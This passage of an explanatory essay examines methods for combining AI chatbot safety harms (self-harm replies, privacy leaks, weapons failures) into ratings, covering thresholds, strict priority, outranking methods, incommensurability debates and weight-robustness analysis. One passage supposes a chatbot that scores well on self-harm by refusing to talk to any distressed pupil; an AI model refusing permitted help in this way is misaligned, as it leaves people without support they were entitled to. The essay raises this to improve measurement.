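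Common Sense Media sets no fixed penalty for missing the 95 per cent threshold. The result affects the ratings for the principles, and reviewers decide whether the failures are serious and frequent enough to determine the overall rating. They also consider how many young people use the product and whether families can turn the feature off. This lets them treat a popular chatbot more strictly than a niche one with the same failure rate, but a company cannot predict how a score of 93 per cent would affect its product's rating.

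The rule still trades severity against likelihood. An infrequent severe harm and a probable "significant" harm, which is less severe, both count as Unacceptable. Someone decided that the first harm's greater severity makes up for its lower likelihood.

### Disputes about where the line goes

Critics of thresholds can fairly say that setting a threshold is as much a choice as setting a weight. Clinical guidance informs the 95 per cent figure, but no clinical study could show that missing one crisis disclosure in 20 is acceptable and missing one in 15 is not. Some members of the hospital panel asked why CMS should penalise the lowest quarter rather than the lowest fifth or tenth.

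A limit on one harm is easier to choose than a weight, but it still implies a very strong comparison with other harms. A clinician can say what share of crisis disclosures a chatbot may miss without having any view on how bad a privacy leak is. But if the chatbot must detect 95 per cent of disclosures, rejecting one that detects 94 per cent means that no improvement in privacy or fairness would make up for the missing percentage point.

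Small differences near a threshold can also change the result. Two hospitals with almost identical safety records can end up one star apart, and chance may decide which gets the lower rating. Suppose a chatbot must detect at least 95 of 100 crisis disclosures to pass a test. A chatbot with a true detection rate of 95 per cent will fail about 38 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 92 per cent will pass about 18 per cent of the time.

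More test conversations would make both mistakes rarer. Some panel members suggested penalising only hospitals whose safety results were significantly worse than others', which would protect borderline hospitals but let some poor ones through. A rater could also use a penalty that starts at zero at the line and grows as results get worse. That removes the jump, but the rater has to choose how fast the penalty grows, which brings back an exchange rate. It may be better to accept the jump, since a five-star scale already has four boundaries where a tiny difference lowers the rating by a star, and a cap adds one more.

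The hospital line has a further problem: it is relative, so a quarter of hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter, however much they all improve. The Hospital IQR Program acknowledges that a hospital's rating could fall even though its performance had improved. Its presenters defended the quartile as a way to press all hospitals towards safer care, not only a few extremely poor performers. A fixed standard such as 95 per cent avoids the problem because every product could pass, but the rater has to raise it when it becomes too easy to meet.

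Any such rule also needs data about the harm. Hospitals with fewer than three safety measures are exempt from both the cap and the reduction, which worried some of the patients and carers the Yale centre consulted. In 2026, 749 rated hospitals had enough measures in only four of the five groups, and the group they lacked was most often safety. Patients will also find it hard to tell which hospitals have been capped, because CMS does not mark them on its public website.

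### Judging each system by its worst category

A rater can give each system the score of its worst category instead of setting a separate limit for each category. On the scale from 0 (best of the three) to 1 (worst), System A scores 1 overall because it is the worst on self-harm and weapons, and System B scores 1 because it is the worst on privacy. System C's category scores are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60, so it scores 0.60 overall and ranks first.

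This rule needs no weights, but it does need a scale for comparing a bad result for privacy with a bad result for weapons. The choice of scale can determine the overall score.

| Worst-category score | A | B | C | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 200 | 500 | 320 | A |
| Scale from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | C |
| Swing-weighting panel's exchange rates, in leaks | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | B |

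The last row uses the school authority panel's rates, which count one weapons failure as 50 leaks and one dangerous self-harm reply as 8 leaks. At these rates, weapons is the worst category for every system. The 0 to 1 scale favours C only when the comparison is limited to these three systems. Adding the very poor System D stretches the self-harm and weapons scales, and A then wins with 0.10 to C's 0.55.

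The rule also ignores everything except the worst category. A system that scores 0.60 on all three harms ranks ahead of one that scores 0.61 on weapons and 0 on the other two. If C's developer eliminated every privacy leak, C's score would still be 0.60. Breaking ties by comparing the second-worst categories helps a little. It puts B ahead of A, but it doesn't apply when the worst scores differ, even by 0.01.

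One compromise between adding scores and taking the worst is to raise each score to a power before adding, so that bad results count for disproportionately more. With squares, B gets 1 and C gets 1.02, so B narrowly wins. With cubes, B still gets 1 but C gets 0.60, so C wins. The rater has to choose the power, which determines how much offsetting the total allows.

### Strict priority

Under a strict priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering, the rater ranks the systems on the most important harm and uses the next harm only to break ties. If weapons come first, B wins with 20 failures. The rater has to order the harms but not say how much more important one is than another. This may appeal to people who believe on moral grounds that nothing can make up for certain harms.

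Strict priority amounts to an extreme exchange rate between harms. In a test of 10,000 conversations, a weighted sum would give the same ranking as strict priority if one weapons failure counted for more than 10,000 dangerous self-harm replies and 10,000 leaks together. If a new system had 21 weapons failures and no other failures, B would rank above it for having one fewer weapons failure, despite its 100 dangerous self-harm replies and 500 leaks. More precise measurement makes this worse because exact ties become rarer, so the other harms hardly ever affect the ranking.

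A supporter might accept this result if one weapons failure could contribute to thousands of deaths. For most harms, a more plausible defence is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose a gap of five or fewer weapons failures counts as a tie, and the system with fewer privacy leaks then ranks higher. Take three systems with 20, 24 and 28 weapons failures and 500, 400 and 300 leaks respectively. The second ranks above the first, and the third above the second, because each has fewer leaks, but the first ranks above the third because it has fewer weapons failures.

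Fixed bands prevent circular rankings. For example, the rater could treat all systems with 20 to 29 weapons failures as equal on weapons. But a system with 29 failures would then again rank above one with 30, however much worse it did on other harms. The rater could instead give a harm priority only when it is bad enough, as in the earlier suggestion to add up harms unless a system helps with weapons in more than 1 per cent of conversations.

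### Outranking methods

Outranking methods compare options in pairs, as Condorcet's rule does, but take some account of the size of the differences. ELECTRE, a family of methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, does so with a veto:

1. For each pair of systems, the analyst adds up the weights of the categories in which the first system is at least as good as the second.
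2. The total has to reach a cutoff, for example 0.6.
3. The first system must not be worse than the second by more than a set amount in any category. Here the veto for privacy is 300 leaks.
4. If the first system passes both tests, it "outranks" the second.

The weights work as votes, as in Condorcet's rule, so the analyst does not need exchange rates or normalised counts. The analyst must still choose a cutoff and a veto level for each harm.

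With equal weights, B scores 0.67 against A because it is better in two of the three categories, but it has 400 more leaks than A, so the veto stops it from outranking A. B does outrank C despite having 180 more leaks, and C outranks A despite having 220 more. This is awkward, because we would normally expect B to outrank anything that C outranks.

The original version of ELECTRE turns these comparisons into a shortlist. No system on the list may outrank another, and every system left off must be outranked by one on it. Here the shortlist is A and B, so C drops out although it outranks A. The result depends heavily on the veto level. At 450 leaks, B outranks both others and wins. At 150, no system outranks any other, so all three stay on the list.

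PROMETHEE, which the Belgian researcher Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, usually produces a full ranking. For each harm, the analyst chooses a difference large enough to count as a complete preference. Smaller differences count proportionally, and larger ones add nothing. Each system's final score is the average strength of preference for it over the others, minus the average strength of preference for the others over it.

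If the analyst gives the harms equal weight and sets the full-preference levels at 50 dangerous self-harm replies, 200 leaks and 10 weapons failures, B comes first with 0.35, then C with −0.08 and A with −0.27. These levels stop a huge advantage on one harm from outweighing everything else, but they also limit how much a huge failure can count against a system. If B's leaks rose from 500 to 5,000, its score would fall only to 0.33 and it would still come first. The standard version of PROMETHEE has no veto, so an analyst who finds that result unacceptable has to add a veto and choose its level.

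## Whether some harms cannot be ranked against each other

With a strict enough veto, ELECTRE leaves Systems A, B and C unranked. Some philosophers think that certain options have no ranking. If they are right, a method that always gives a full ranking will sometimes be wrong, and leaving the three systems unranked is not necessarily a failure of ELECTRE.

People who say that privacy and self-harm "can't be compared" may mean that the harms are incommensurable, so no common unit measures both, or that two outcomes are incomparable, so neither is better and they are not equally good. Weights can still make sense if the harms lack a common unit, but not if the outcomes are incomparable. Philosophers use these words inconsistently. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that they have applied "incommensurable" to "a jumble of loosely related ideas", and the Stanford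 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses it to mean incomparable.

### Ranking without a common unit

The ancient Greeks found that the side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit of measurement. They could still rank the two lengths, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because the diagonal is longer.

People can rank harms in the same way. The school authority's panel had no unit for both leaks and dangerous self-harm replies, but its members could still say which improvement mattered more. If people can rank every pair of outcomes, their ranking of two systems will normally switch as one system's leaks increase, and the trade-off method turns that switching point into an exchange rate. The ranking produces the common unit, which doesn't have to exist beforehand. (Strict priority, which allows no offsetting, is an exception.)

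A weighted total requires every pair of systems to be comparable, because each system gets one number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. If two systems are incomparable, their totals will therefore wrongly rank one above the other or show them as equal. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* notes more generally that assigning a single number to each item cannot represent incomparability. Rabinowicz adds that a more complex representation, such as a list of numbers for each item, might. The original table of failure counts gives each system such a list.

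### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that incomparable options exist starts with two options that seem evenly matched. Suppose a parent has studied Systems A and B and thinks that neither is safer overall. They might be equally safe. To test that, imagine a System A+ that is identical to A except that it has 99 privacy leaks instead of 100.

1. Neither A nor B is safer than the other.
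2. A+ is safer than A, because it has one leak fewer and is otherwise the same.
3. A+ is not safer than B. One leak in 10,000 conversations seems too small to settle a choice that also involves 100 dangerous self-harm replies and 20 weapons failures.
4. If A and B were equally safe, anything safer than A would also be safer than B. So A and B are not equally safe.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career would still not be better than the musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a 1958 version about preferences to Howard Raiffa, Keeney's co-author.

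Anyone who uses exact exchange rates between harms will reject one of the first three steps. The school authority's panel would reject the first, because at its rates B is far safer than A. Suppose instead that one dangerous self-harm reply counts as 2 leaks and one weapons failure counts as 10. Systems A and B then both come to 900 leaks. A+ comes to 899, which makes it safer than B, so the third step is false.

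One extra gram will tip a balance with exactly a tonne on each side, so a single leak might also decide the matter, even though that may seem absurd. We accept this for weight because we have good reason to think every object has an exact weight. The question is whether we have similar reason to think every chatbot has an exact overall level of safety.

### Ignorance or vagueness

Suppose System A stays fixed while the number of leaks from System B varies. With 100 leaks, B dominates A. With 9,000, nearly everyone would say that A is safer. Suppose also that a thoughtful panel can't rank the two systems when B has between 300 and 700 leaks. Philosophers have offered four main explanations for cases like this.

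The simplest explanation is that B stops being safer than A at some exact number of leaks, perhaps 463, and the panel doesn't know what that number is. Some philosophers support this view by arguing that a word like "safer" only makes sense if, of any two things, one is at least as safe as the other. A composite score would then be an estimate of something real, and the rater should admit that it could be badly wrong. More test conversations wouldn't help, because the panel already knows how many failures each system has, and it is hard to see what other evidence could show that the number was 463.

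The philosopher John Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and perhaps there is no exact number of leaks at which B stops being safer. A rater could draw the line at 400, 500 or 600 leaks, and each would be an acceptable way to make "safer" precise. Where acceptable lines give different answers, it is neither true nor false that B is safer than A. A single score is then based on only one of these lines and doesn't show that others were acceptable.

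Broome's original argument relied on the collapsing principle. Applied to safety, it says that if A is definitely not safer than B, but it is unclear whether B is safer than A, then B is definitely safer. In his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson. For his holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which could only be true if France were definitely large.

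Broome still defends vagueness, mainly because of what can happen over a series of choices. He borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who must either stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. A school could similarly choose A over a version of B with 400 leaks, then switch a year later, when the 400-leak version is no longer available, to a version of B with 600 leaks. If A is incomparable with both versions of B, the school never chose a worse option than the one it rejected. Yet it has ended up with 600 leaks when it could have had 400 and the same number of other failures.

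If the comparison is only vague, the school made a mistake. It should have chosen B in the first year if the line is above 400, and kept A in the second if the line is at 400 or below. One of the choices was therefore wrong on any acceptable line, although there may be no fact about which one. This is also a practical reason to keep weights fixed, even if no set of weights is uniquely correct, because a school that applied the same weights in both years could not have made both choices.

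### Parity, or no comparison at all

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Two options are "on a par" if they are comparable but none of the other three relations holds. Her examples include Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other, though calling them exactly equal would be odd.

Part of the case for parity is the chaining argument. It starts with the version of B that has 100 leaks, which is clearly comparable with A because it is better, and adds leaks one at a time. If a single extra leak can never turn a comparable pair into one that cannot be compared, then B is still comparable with A at 500 leaks. But according to the small-improvement argument, neither system is safer at this point and they are not equally safe. If both arguments work, there must be a fourth relation, parity.

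Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, so a single grain should still be a heap. The reasoning fails because "heap" is vague, and Elson argues that "is comparable with" may be vague too. The objection is serious because the chaining argument depends on the same kind of tiny steps. The small-improvement argument cannot settle the matter either. *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that this argument fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

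In a draft chapter, Chang argues that an arbitrary ruling leaves a hard comparison open. If officials declare that anyone with fewer than 10,000 hairs is bald, there is nothing more to find out about a borderline case. But if a rater declares that one weapons failure equals 10 leaks, we can still sensibly ask whether A is safer than B. Likewise, few people would think that PatientAgentBench's weight of 2.0 for clinical safety settled how much clinical safety matters.

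Raz thought that options like the two careers cannot be compared at all. His view and Chang's have the same consequence for a published score. If B has 500 leaks and falls within the gap, neither A nor B is safer, and they are not equally safe. But any pair of numbers the rater prints will imply either that one is safer or that they are equally safe.

The two views can differ about what a buyer may do. Chang holds that a choice is justified only if some comparison supports it. Parity is a comparison, so a school could reasonably buy either system if the two are on a par, but neither choice is justified if they cannot be compared. Raz and the economist Amartya Sen set a lower standard, that no available option is better. A school that accepts this standard can buy either system whichever view is right.

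Reporting a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang argues that ranges cannot represent parity. One difficulty arises if the rater treats systems with overlapping ranges as unranked. If system A scores 60–80 for safety and system A+ scores 60.1–80.1, A+ is clearly safer, but the rater would have to leave the two unranked because their ranges overlap.

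Parity would also change how we interpret disagreement between reviewers. On Rabinowicz's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Two reviewers could then rank such options in opposite orders without either being mistaken, and averaging their grades would not bring the rater closer to a correct ranking.

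### Harms with several dimensions

People often rank very different things with confidence, so a difference in kind doesn't by itself make two harms incomparable. Almost everyone, for example, would accept one leaked email address to prevent a hundred dangerous replies about suicide.

Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, ask how comparisons on separate dimensions combine into an overall comparison. They defend the rule that an option is better overall than any option it dominates. Chang had questioned even this rule, arguing that adding pleasure to a life can make it unbalanced and therefore worse. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if balance matters, it is itself a dimension, so the more pleasant life is worse on one dimension and does not dominate the other.

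A safety rater can respond in the same way. A chatbot might give very few dangerous replies about self-harm because it refuses to talk to any distressed pupil. It could appear to dominate its competitors until the rater added a measure of unhelpful refusals.

Hedden and Muñoz reject a stronger rule, which says that an option is better overall if it is better on one dimension and *not worse* on the others, even if it is not at least as good on them. The two rules differ when options are incomparable on a single dimension, because neither option is then worse than the other or at least as good. Suppose a leaked medical record and a leaked home address are incomparable harms, whether the address is current or old, although leaking an old address is less harmful than leaking a current one. The following example uses invented products to adapt their counterexample.

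| What each product leaks about | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Medical record | Old address | Current address |
| Parents | Current address | Medical record | Old address |
| Teachers | Old address | Current address | Medical record |

The stronger rule ranks Product 1 above Product 2 because Product 1 is better for teachers and not worse for anyone else. For the same reason, it ranks Product 2 above Product 3, which is worse for pupils, and Product 3 above Product 1, which is worse for parents, so the ranking is circular.

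Hedden and Muñoz suggest that when two options are incomparable on one dimension, this can count towards their being incomparable overall. A rater who can't rank two systems on privacy therefore shouldn't leave privacy out and rank them on the remaining categories alone. But Hedden and Muñoz's argument assumes that some options are incomparable on a single dimension, and it doesn't show that having several kinds of harm is enough to create incomparability.

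Because System A dominates System D, it is safer whether the hard cases are best explained by ignorance, vagueness, parity or incomparability.

### Trade-offs that seem improper

Some philosophers object to comparing certain values even when people can do it. Raz imagines someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is because part of being a companion is refusing to weigh companionship against money. He does not claim that companionship is worth more than money, because then people who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. He thinks they are not, and that they have chosen a different kind of life that leaves them incapable of companionship.

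Elizabeth Anderson argues that when there is no good reason to compare the overall value of two things, the comparison can lack a true answer. Ranking every work of art, for example, would be pointless. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would normally think about what they owe each person, not which of the two is more valuable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related argument about law, that putting different goods on a single scale can misrepresent how people value them.

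Chang replies that people sometimes need to make the comparisons that Anderson considers pointless. This seems right for safety ratings, which exist to help people choose. Raz's argument is also hard to extend to a rater, because it concerns people in a relationship, such as friends or a parent and child, and a rater has no such relationship with the people whose data leaks.

The distress people feel when choosing between harms is weak evidence that the harms can't be ranked. The philosopher James Griffin observed that a loss can feel irreplaceable even when the person chose the better option. For example, someone who prefers vanilla ice cream can choose two scoops of it and still miss the chocolate.

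In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react to these comparisons. They call a value "sacred" if a community treats it as infinitely important and refuses to trade it for ordinary goods. When they asked politically active students about buying and selling various things, outrage averaged 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7 for things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights, compared with 2.68 for ordinary purchases such as food and houses. Libertarians showed little outrage at any of these trades, so which trades people accept depends partly on their politics.

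In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital manager deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In one version, which Tetlock and colleagues call a "taboo" trade-off, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other, a "tragic" trade-off, another child needed the same liver.

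| Average outrage at the manager (1–7) | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Money or Johnny: keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another child: either outcome | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Long deliberation made people think better of a manager who had to choose between two children, but worse of one who weighed a child against money. The second manager attracted more outrage for deliberating longer even if he saved the child. A rater who works out how many frauds equal a suicide could provoke a similar reaction, and might be tempted to hide the calculation. The reaction to comparing suicide with privacy is harder to predict, because many people may regard both life and privacy as sacred.

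These results show what makes people angry, but they don't show that the trade-off is wrong. The hospital's equipment and doctors would presumably save patients too, so the money in the experiment may represent other people's lives. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

### Every safety budget already has a rate

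Tetlock also describes the economists' reply, that nobody can avoid taboo trade-offs when resources are scarce. Suppose a developer has enough engineering time for one of two fixes. The first would prevent 10 weapons failures per 10,000 conversations, and the second 300 privacy leaks. If the developer picks the first fix because it prevents more harm, it is treating one weapons failure as at least as bad as 30 leaks. If it refuses to state that rate, the same users go unprotected and have a harder time challenging the decision.

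Sacred values can make it attractive to leave harms unranked. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, propose that such values can make decisions easier because people refuse to consider the trade-off. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* similarly attributes their power to removing "the need to make trade-offs". This spares only the decision-maker, since the leaks or the weapons failures still happen.

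This is a strong argument for openness, but it doesn't prove that every pair of harms has a correct exchange rate. The developer had to pick one of the fixes, and could have done so without believing it was better. Broome argues that rationality doesn't generally require someone to think one option is better before choosing it. A single decision also gives only a limit on the rate, and the developer's next decision may imply a different one. A budget shows how an organisation behaved, and people can reasonably ask the organisation to explain that behaviour whether or not a correct rate exists.

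### Choosing without a single scale

Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998), in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*, defend "weak comparability", the view that some conflicts between values are irreducible but people can still choose rationally by using practical judgement. Under "strong comparability", by contrast, a single term such as "better" ranks all possible actions.

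Martinez-Alier and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who in 1919 described two factories with the same output. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, while the other uses 300 workers and 40 tons. In a market, prices would show which was cheaper. Neurath was interested in a planned economy, where the choice would depend on questions such as whether water or solar power might replace coal, and whether people in the future might freeze without it. He saw no way to reduce these considerations to one unit. The economist Ludwig von Mises took this to mean that a planned economy could not be rational, because economic calculation requires prices. Martinez-Alier and colleagues reply that Mises was wrong to assume that rational choice needs a common unit.

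They support their position by looking at the word "good". A good economist is not necessarily a good person, so "better" often needs a noun after it. Similarly, one chatbot might be a better maths tutor but a worse confidant than another, with no answer to which is simply better.

Martinez-Alier and colleagues accept putting money values on nature, as long as decisions don't rest on those values alone. They recommend tables that show how each option performs on each criterion, and methods such as vetoes that limit how far a good result on one criterion can offset a bad result on another. They don't think a formula should determine the decision. A safety rater who followed this advice would publish the failure counts and any limits, and leave the rest to discussion.

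"Practical judgement" gives outsiders little to check. Two committees could read the same table and choose different chatbots without either stating a weight that a critic could dispute. The confidential judgements behind the Future of Life Institute's domain grades have the same drawback. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* suggests a more structured approach, in which accepting incommensurability helps to combine criteria such as cost-effectiveness with public deliberation. Presumably the criteria would rule out some options, and deliberation would decide among the rest.

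### What choosing the weights can do

If parity is real, exact weights will sometimes produce a ranking where none exists. If a dangerous self-harm reply counts as 2 leaks and a weapons failure counts as 10, A and B tie. If a weapons failure counts as 9 instead, A wins by 880 to 860, and if it counts as 11, B wins by 940 to 920. If the two systems are on a par, none of these results is more accurate than the others. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might also be on a par, despite Z.ai's tiny lead in the Safety Index, and better evidence about the companies would not necessarily change that.

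A rater who weights options on a par does more than break a tie. If two options were tied, a slight improvement to one would make it the better option. Options on a par can stay on a par after such an improvement, so a school that had chosen B would have no obligation to switch if A had one fewer leak. Unlike a coin toss, the weights also apply to every later comparison.

Chang thinks that most reasons are "given", meaning that they come from facts about the options. When options are on a par, given reasons don't settle the choice, but a person can create a "will-based" reason by committing to one option. Sartre's student might commit himself to his mother, which would give him a new reason to stay with her. A school could likewise commit itself to being a place where pupils can safely talk about suicide, and train its staff accordingly. It would then have more reason than another school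 to avoid dangerous replies about self-harm.

Broome doubts that commitments can solve the whole problem, because they may still leave some options unranked. Chang accepts that people can "drift" into a decision without committing to anything. On her view, a committee that settles on a weight of 30 per cent just to end a long meeting has not created the kind of reason that a commitment creates.

Commitment is even less help to a rater whose scores are for other people. The student is deciding how to live his own life, but a rater's commitment cannot make a leak matter less to the person whose address it reveals. Publishing the weights does create some ordinary reasons to keep them, because companies and schools will plan around them and fixed weights prevent the kind of sequence that left the school with 600 leaks. But a rater who had published quite different weights would have the same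 reasons to keep those.

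## Ranking without exact weights

A rater who cannot justify one set of weights over the others can publish only the comparisons that come out the same under all of them. In the simplest case, dominance, System A ranks above System D under any positive weights, so the rater doesn't need to choose weights to compare the two.

Most raters have some view about the weights. They may be sure, for example, that privacy deserves more than a token weight but less than 90 per cent of the total. They can then rank one system above another if it does better under every acceptable set of weights, and leave the pair unranked if the order depends on which acceptable set is used. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, call a comparison robust if no weights in the chosen set reverse it. The ranking is complete if the rater accepts only one set of weights, but if the rater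 rules none out, it covers only the pairs in which one system dominates the other.

The rule also shows where people with different values agree. The school authority's panel gave privacy a weight of 0.18, and the privacy campaigners gave it 0.53. System B ranks above System C under both sets of weights, so the authority can report that ranking without choosing between them. The two groups disagree about how System A compares with B and with C.

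### Preferences with gaps

Economists reached a similar rule by asking how a consistent person would choose if they could not rank some pairs of options. The standard theory of choice under risk assumes that people can rank any two gambles. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, recall that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had doubts about this assumption in their own theory. Robert Aumann thought the assumption "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" and worked out a version of the theory without it in 1962.

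In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved what follows if we drop that assumption and keep two others. One is independence: someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when a coin toss might replace both with the same third gamble. The other is continuity, which excludes sudden jumps such as those of strict priority. As *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) summarises the result, a set of utility functions then represents the person's preferences, and one gamble ranks above another when it has the higher expected utility according to every function in the set. (McCarthy and colleagues show that the two conditions are not always enough when the options have uncountably many dimensions, but a table of three harms is nowhere near that.)

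If the person also adds up harms, each utility function corresponds to one set of weights. A panel may therefore be unable to rank A and B because it is using several sets of weights at once, not because it is confused. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that the "person" can also be a group whose members each have their own utility function.

The theorem supports the form of the rule but does not determine which weights belong in the set. Two people could both meet its conditions with quite different sets. It also does not explain why a gap exists. The options may be on a par, or the person may not have thought hard enough.

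### Working with a range

Suppose the rater rescales each harm from 0 to 1 over Systems A, B and C and gives privacy a weight of p. The totals, where lower is safer, are

A: 1 − p

B: p

C: 0.6 − 0.05p

The split of the remaining weight between self-harm and weapons makes no difference, because each system has the same score on both. B beats A whenever p is below 0.5. C never comes first, because it would need p to be above 0.57 to beat B and below 0.42 to beat A.

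If everyone involved agrees that p should be between 0.2 and 0.4, they can identify B as the safest system without settling the exact weight, because B's total is at most 0.4, while C's is about 0.58 and A's is at least 0.6. If they can agree only on a range from 0.3 to 0.6, they can't identify a single safest system, because B is safest at the low end and A at the high end. The rater can still say that C is not the safest at any weight in that range. A cautious buyer might choose C anyway, because if p could take any value, C's total would never be more than 0.6 above the best system's, whereas A's or B's could be a full point above it.

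*Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) builds its set of weights from an agreed minimum and maximum for each component. An earlier version of the paper (Seth and McGillivray, 2016) applied the method to countries' progress on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013. More than two thirds of the improvements were not robust, so a government could truthfully announce progress under the official weights that would not appear under other acceptable weights.

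Foster and colleagues start instead from one set of weights and ask how confident the rater is in it. For example, a rater might start with equal weights but accept that a quarter of the total could go to any of the harms. The weight on privacy could then be anything from 0.25 to 0.5. B beats A throughout that range except at 0.5, where they tie, so B is sure to stay ahead only if less than a quarter of the total is in doubt.

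As with thresholds, a small change in a range's limits can change the result. B wins if the upper limit is 0.49, but there is no clear winner if it is 0.51. The result also depends on the scale. Adding System D to the comparison lowers the tipping point between A and B from 0.5 to about 0.09, so the agreed range of 0.2 to 0.4 makes A the winner instead of B.

Agreeing on limits to the exchange rates is safer. Suppose everyone accepts that one dangerous self-harm reply is worse than four privacy leaks. B's 100 fewer dangerous replies then outweigh its 400 extra leaks, even if weapons failures have zero weight, and adding System D does not change this result. The school authority's panel would easily accept the limit, since its own rate was eight leaks. The campaigners would not, because their weights imply a rate of 1.6 leaks.

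### Testing the weights

In ordinary sensitivity analysis, the analyst starts with one set of weights and varies it to see whether the ranking changes. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) is a typical example. The analysts let each score vary by up to 10 per cent in either direction, repeated this 10,000 times, and then varied the weights too. The leading option generally stayed first. They found that it would lose first place when cost had more weight than the combined weight of job opportunities, customer satisfaction and two measures of queueing.

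Reporting the tipping point, the weight at which the ranking changes, is more useful than reporting that the ranking survives a 10 per cent change in weights. Nobody knows whether reasonable people's weights differ by 10 per cent or by a factor of ten, so passing the 10 per cent test may prove little. With the tipping point, readers can check the ranking against their own views.

In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, the analyst draws thousands of sets of weights at random instead of choosing one, ranks the options under each set and counts the results. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) defines the two main outputs. The rank acceptability index is the share of draws in which an option takes a given place, and the pairwise winning index is the share in which one option beats another.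 If every combination of three weights is equally likely, the chatbots' rank acceptability is as follows.

| Per cent of weightings | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 25.0 | 8.5 | 66.5 |
| System B | 75.0 | 6.6 | 18.4 |
| System C | 0 | 84.9 | 15.1 |

The analysis can also work backwards to find the weights that would put each option first, as *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains. The average of those weights is the option's "central weight vector". System B's vector has a weight of 0.22 on privacy and 0.39 on each of the other harms, while System A's has 0.67 on privacy and 0.17 on each of the others. A buyer can see which set of weights is closer to their own priorities.

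*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries by AI capacity. The index gives research 26 per cent of the weight and government strategy 4 per cent. Moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea swap places. Campello and colleagues then drew weights at random and ranked the countries by which one in each pair scored higher more often. With the usual weighted sum, the United States, China and Singapore kept the top three places, while the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh.

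They describe the new ranking as more robust. It ordered about a tenth of all pairs of countries differently from a typical random weighting, compared with a quarter for the official ranking. But they had built the new ranking from those same random weightings, so it was bound to fit them better. The random weightings also gave each criterion the same average weight, which cut research from 26 per cent to about 14 and raised government strategy from 4 to about 14. The United Kingdom may have fallen more because of that change than because its position was fragile.

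### A uniform spread is also a choice

Arcidiacono and colleagues point out that treating all weightings as equally likely is an assumption and need not be true. Making that assumption is still a choice, and it can change the answer, as it does for the three chatbots.

| How the analyst draws the weights | B first, per cent | A first, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of three weights equally likely | 75 | 25 |
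| Each weight drawn separately between 0 and 1, then rescaled to add up to 1 | 83 | 17 |
| Privacy split into two categories, every combination of four weights equally likely | 50 | 50 |
| System D added, every combination of three weights equally likely | 17 | 83 |

The second row uses Campello and colleagues' method of drawing weights. The third row assumes that A is best and B is worst on both kinds of leak. A rater who wanted A to look better could simply split privacy into two kinds of leak or add a bad competitor, and still claim to have favoured no weights.

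The weights can also be drawn from other spreads. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) describes the Dirichlet distribution, which gives the uniform spread at one setting. At low settings, each draw puts nearly all the weight on one harm, and B comes first about two thirds of the time because it is best on two of the three harms. At high settings, the draws cluster around equal weights and B nearly always comes first.

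Arcidiacono and colleagues would instead estimate the spread of weights from a person's own choices. They ask the person to compare some pairs of options, find a set of weights that fits the answers, and treat other weights as less likely the further they are from that set. The spread is then based on evidence about someone's attitudes rather than chosen arbitrarily, but the analyst still has to choose whom to ask and how likelihood falls with distance.

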